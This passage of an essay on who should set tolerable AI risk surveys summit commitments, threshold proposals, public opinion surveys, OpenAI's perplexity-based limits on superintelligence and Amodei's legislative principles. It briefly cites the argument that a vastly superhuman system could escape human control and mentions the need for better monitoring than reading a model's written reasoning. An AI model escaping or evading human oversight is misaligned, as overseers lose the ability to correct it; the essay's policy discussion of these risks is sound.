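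In a separate statement, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work to identify thresholds for severe risk. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The companies delivered their frameworks but, as Stelling and colleagues found, did poorly at stating how much risk they would tolerate. Anthropic's February 2026 decision to pause only if it has a significant lead is also hard to reconcile with the promise not to go ahead when risks are too high, which made no exception for close competition.

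As of late 2026, the governments at the Seoul summit do not appear to have published a common threshold for intolerable risk. The declaration at the Paris summit contained no thresholds, and neither the United States nor Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, signed it. The EU later required providers of the most capable models to write acceptance criteria, but let each provider choose its own. Companies could therefore argue, with some justification, that they never received the government advice they had promised to take.

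### Two proposals for filling the gap

Campos and colleagues would leave each developer to state its own risk tolerance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends thresholds that companies and governments could adopt. It argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds because waiting for complete data could mean waiting until the harm has happened.

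Raman and colleagues list eight categories of harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and deception as well as discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption. A developer could follow the method of Campos and colleagues perfectly and never consider unfair hiring if it had left that off its list of risks. The recommendations from Raman and colleagues make such an omission easier to notice, though a company can still ignore them.

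Neither proposal settles who has the final say. A developer that states a 10% yearly tolerance for damage to infrastructure has been more open than its rivals, but the people who depend on that infrastructure haven't agreed to the figure. Khlaaf and Myers West want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary to decide how many deaths are tolerable and whose safety counts. They don't explain how these bodies would reach agreement, or what developers should do in the meantime.

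### Asking the public

One way to find out what risk people would accept is to ask them. Self-driving cars suit this approach because people already know roughly what a car crash is like. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept different frequencies of traffic risk, and compared the answers for self-driving cars with those for cars driven by people.

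Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally acceptable, and Liu and colleagues treated this as the limit of tolerable risk. About half of the respondents wanted a risk roughly a hundred times lower than the current one, which the team treated as broadly acceptable. These two levels resemble British regulators' categories of tolerable and broadly acceptable risk, and an engineer could use either as a target.

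Survey questions about advanced AI are usually less precise. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, asked more than 3,000 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant slower development, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and nine percent chose faster development.

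In the same year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. It reported that 64% thought such systems should never be developed, or not until they are proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured the fastest possible development.

These answers are good evidence against the claim that Americans want speed above all, but weak evidence of how much risk they would accept. Someone who would accept a month's delay for better rules gives Gallup the same answer as someone who would accept ten years. Someone who wants AI "proven safe" may mean a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster or no chance at all. The campaigners' question also groups people who would allow superhuman AI under some conditions with people who would ban it outright.

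Asking people for a number would be more informative but harder to do well. Liu and colleagues could compare self-driving cars with a familiar risk, but there is no familiar rate of disasters caused by superhuman AI. Few people have a settled view on whether 1 in 10,000 is much worse than 1 in 100,000. Opinions would probably be steadier if a group of citizens questioned experts and discussed the costs before answering. Public inquiries into British nuclear power stations did something similar. Until someone tries this for AI, legislators can use surveys to learn which way the public leans, but not to set the limit.

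### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each limit.

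Altman and Brockman write that "society must answer" the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence. They also suggest basing the limits on a technical measure called perplexity, used alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for the measure eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads part of a document and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

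log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

with *n* = *N*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki links OpenAI's scores to the abilities that appeared at each stage. The middle column below converts the scores into a typical probability for the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

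| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, which might include finding a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. Perplexity has some advantages as a measure for setting the limit. Tests of particular skills become useless once models get nearly everything right, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called it a good candidate for one measure among several.

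Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in the measure. Developers test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare, and the scores don't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and near that floor a small improvement may represent a large gain in intelligence. Most importantly for a safety limit, step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. If two companies stopped at 0.72 and one then trained its model intensively to attack computers, that model would be more dangerous than the other despite having the same score.

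The other tests that OpenAI wants to use might reveal the difference, but the assessment would then depend largely on those tests. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the scores. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI calculated its published figures on its internal code and that third parties can't verify them.

Society can decide the limit even if experts choose the scale, just as citizens can choose a speed limit without designing a speedometer. This is close to Starr's division of labour. But drivers and voters know roughly what 100 kilometres an hour means, and statisticians can estimate how many deaths a higher limit would cause. Nobody can yet tell a voter what would happen at 0.70, and Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear there. The proposed limits are also supposed to be relative to human intelligence, but perplexity, as he presents it, includes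 no comparison with people.

In practice, then, whoever interprets the scores would have most of the influence over the limit. Pachocki describes an industry standard that developers would commit to, and OpenAI has already proposed that the first condition should be about monitoring. Altman and Brockman leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. They say society must answer the question but don't describe a procedure for doing so.

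### Amodei's proposal for legislation

Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published proposals that give governments a clearer role. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for American legislation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) give the details:

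- Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and authorities could block those that pose an unacceptable risk to society.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
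- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that the government should be able to "block or deter the deployment" of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Amodei now goes further and would let officials stop training too. Under Starr's division, giving officials this power is an improvement on a company's internal committee, because an official could overrule the developer's judgement of what is acceptable.

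But "unacceptable" still has no numerical threshold. Amodei writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", which could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, which leaves the company to decide what would convince it. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and worries that companies could easily game them.

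The waiting period is simpler to enforce, because an inspector can check dates instead of estimating risk. It would also give researchers time to study a model before developers use it to help build the next one. But someone would still have to decide which models are "much more capable" and how long a wait is enough. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

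Some politicians want stricter rules. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The bill would prohibit a kind of system, much as the EU has banned social scoring, though officials would still need a test for "too powerful". President Trump, by contrast, has argued for milder rules because China might catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his company.

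### Expertise, consent, accountability and speed

Developers have the best claim to expertise, and any sensible procedure would include them. They know how their models work and which tests are easy to cheat. But their knowledge is mostly about the size of the risk, and they profit from going ahead. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay appeared. An established company may also gain from strict rules if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them, and critics raised this worry about Amodei's earlier proposals. A developer's interest can therefore bias its advice toward rules that are too lax or too strict.

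Consent is a stronger reason for public decisions. A person whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack may never have used the model that made it possible, and so hasn't accepted the risk as a skier does. Nobody can ask each person separately, so elected representatives usually decide for them. This works imperfectly for AI because a law passed in Washington could set the level of risk for people in Nairobi and Athens, who have no vote there. OpenAI appeals to "society" without specifying which one. International agreement would address this problem better, but the Seoul governments' record is not encouraging.

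Someone also has to be accountable for a bad decision. Voters can remove a minister who tolerated too much risk, and courts can make a negligent company pay damages. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed the new rules. That would stop a developer from treating a weak legal standard as permission to be careless. Liability would help less with a disaster too large for the company to pay for, so the power to block a model beforehand matters more for the worst risks.

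The most serious argument for leaving decisions with developers is that a legislature that tried to approve each new test would always be late. In June, Amodei complained that AI advances at "a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Pachocki thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of text.

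However, the number of deaths that people will tolerate changes more slowly than tests, warning signs and safeguards, which have to be revised each time a company releases a model. A legislature could set the tolerable level and let a regulator, with developers' help, keep updating the measures that serve as proxies for it. British nuclear regulation already works roughly like this, with long-lived limits on deaths and technical guidance that inspectors update.

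Agreeing on even the first level might take years. Until then, officials with the power Amodei proposes could decide case by case which risks are unacceptable and publish their reasons. British courts and regulators developed the "gross disproportion" test gradually in a similar way, and companies had to obey it long before anyone suggested a factor of ten.
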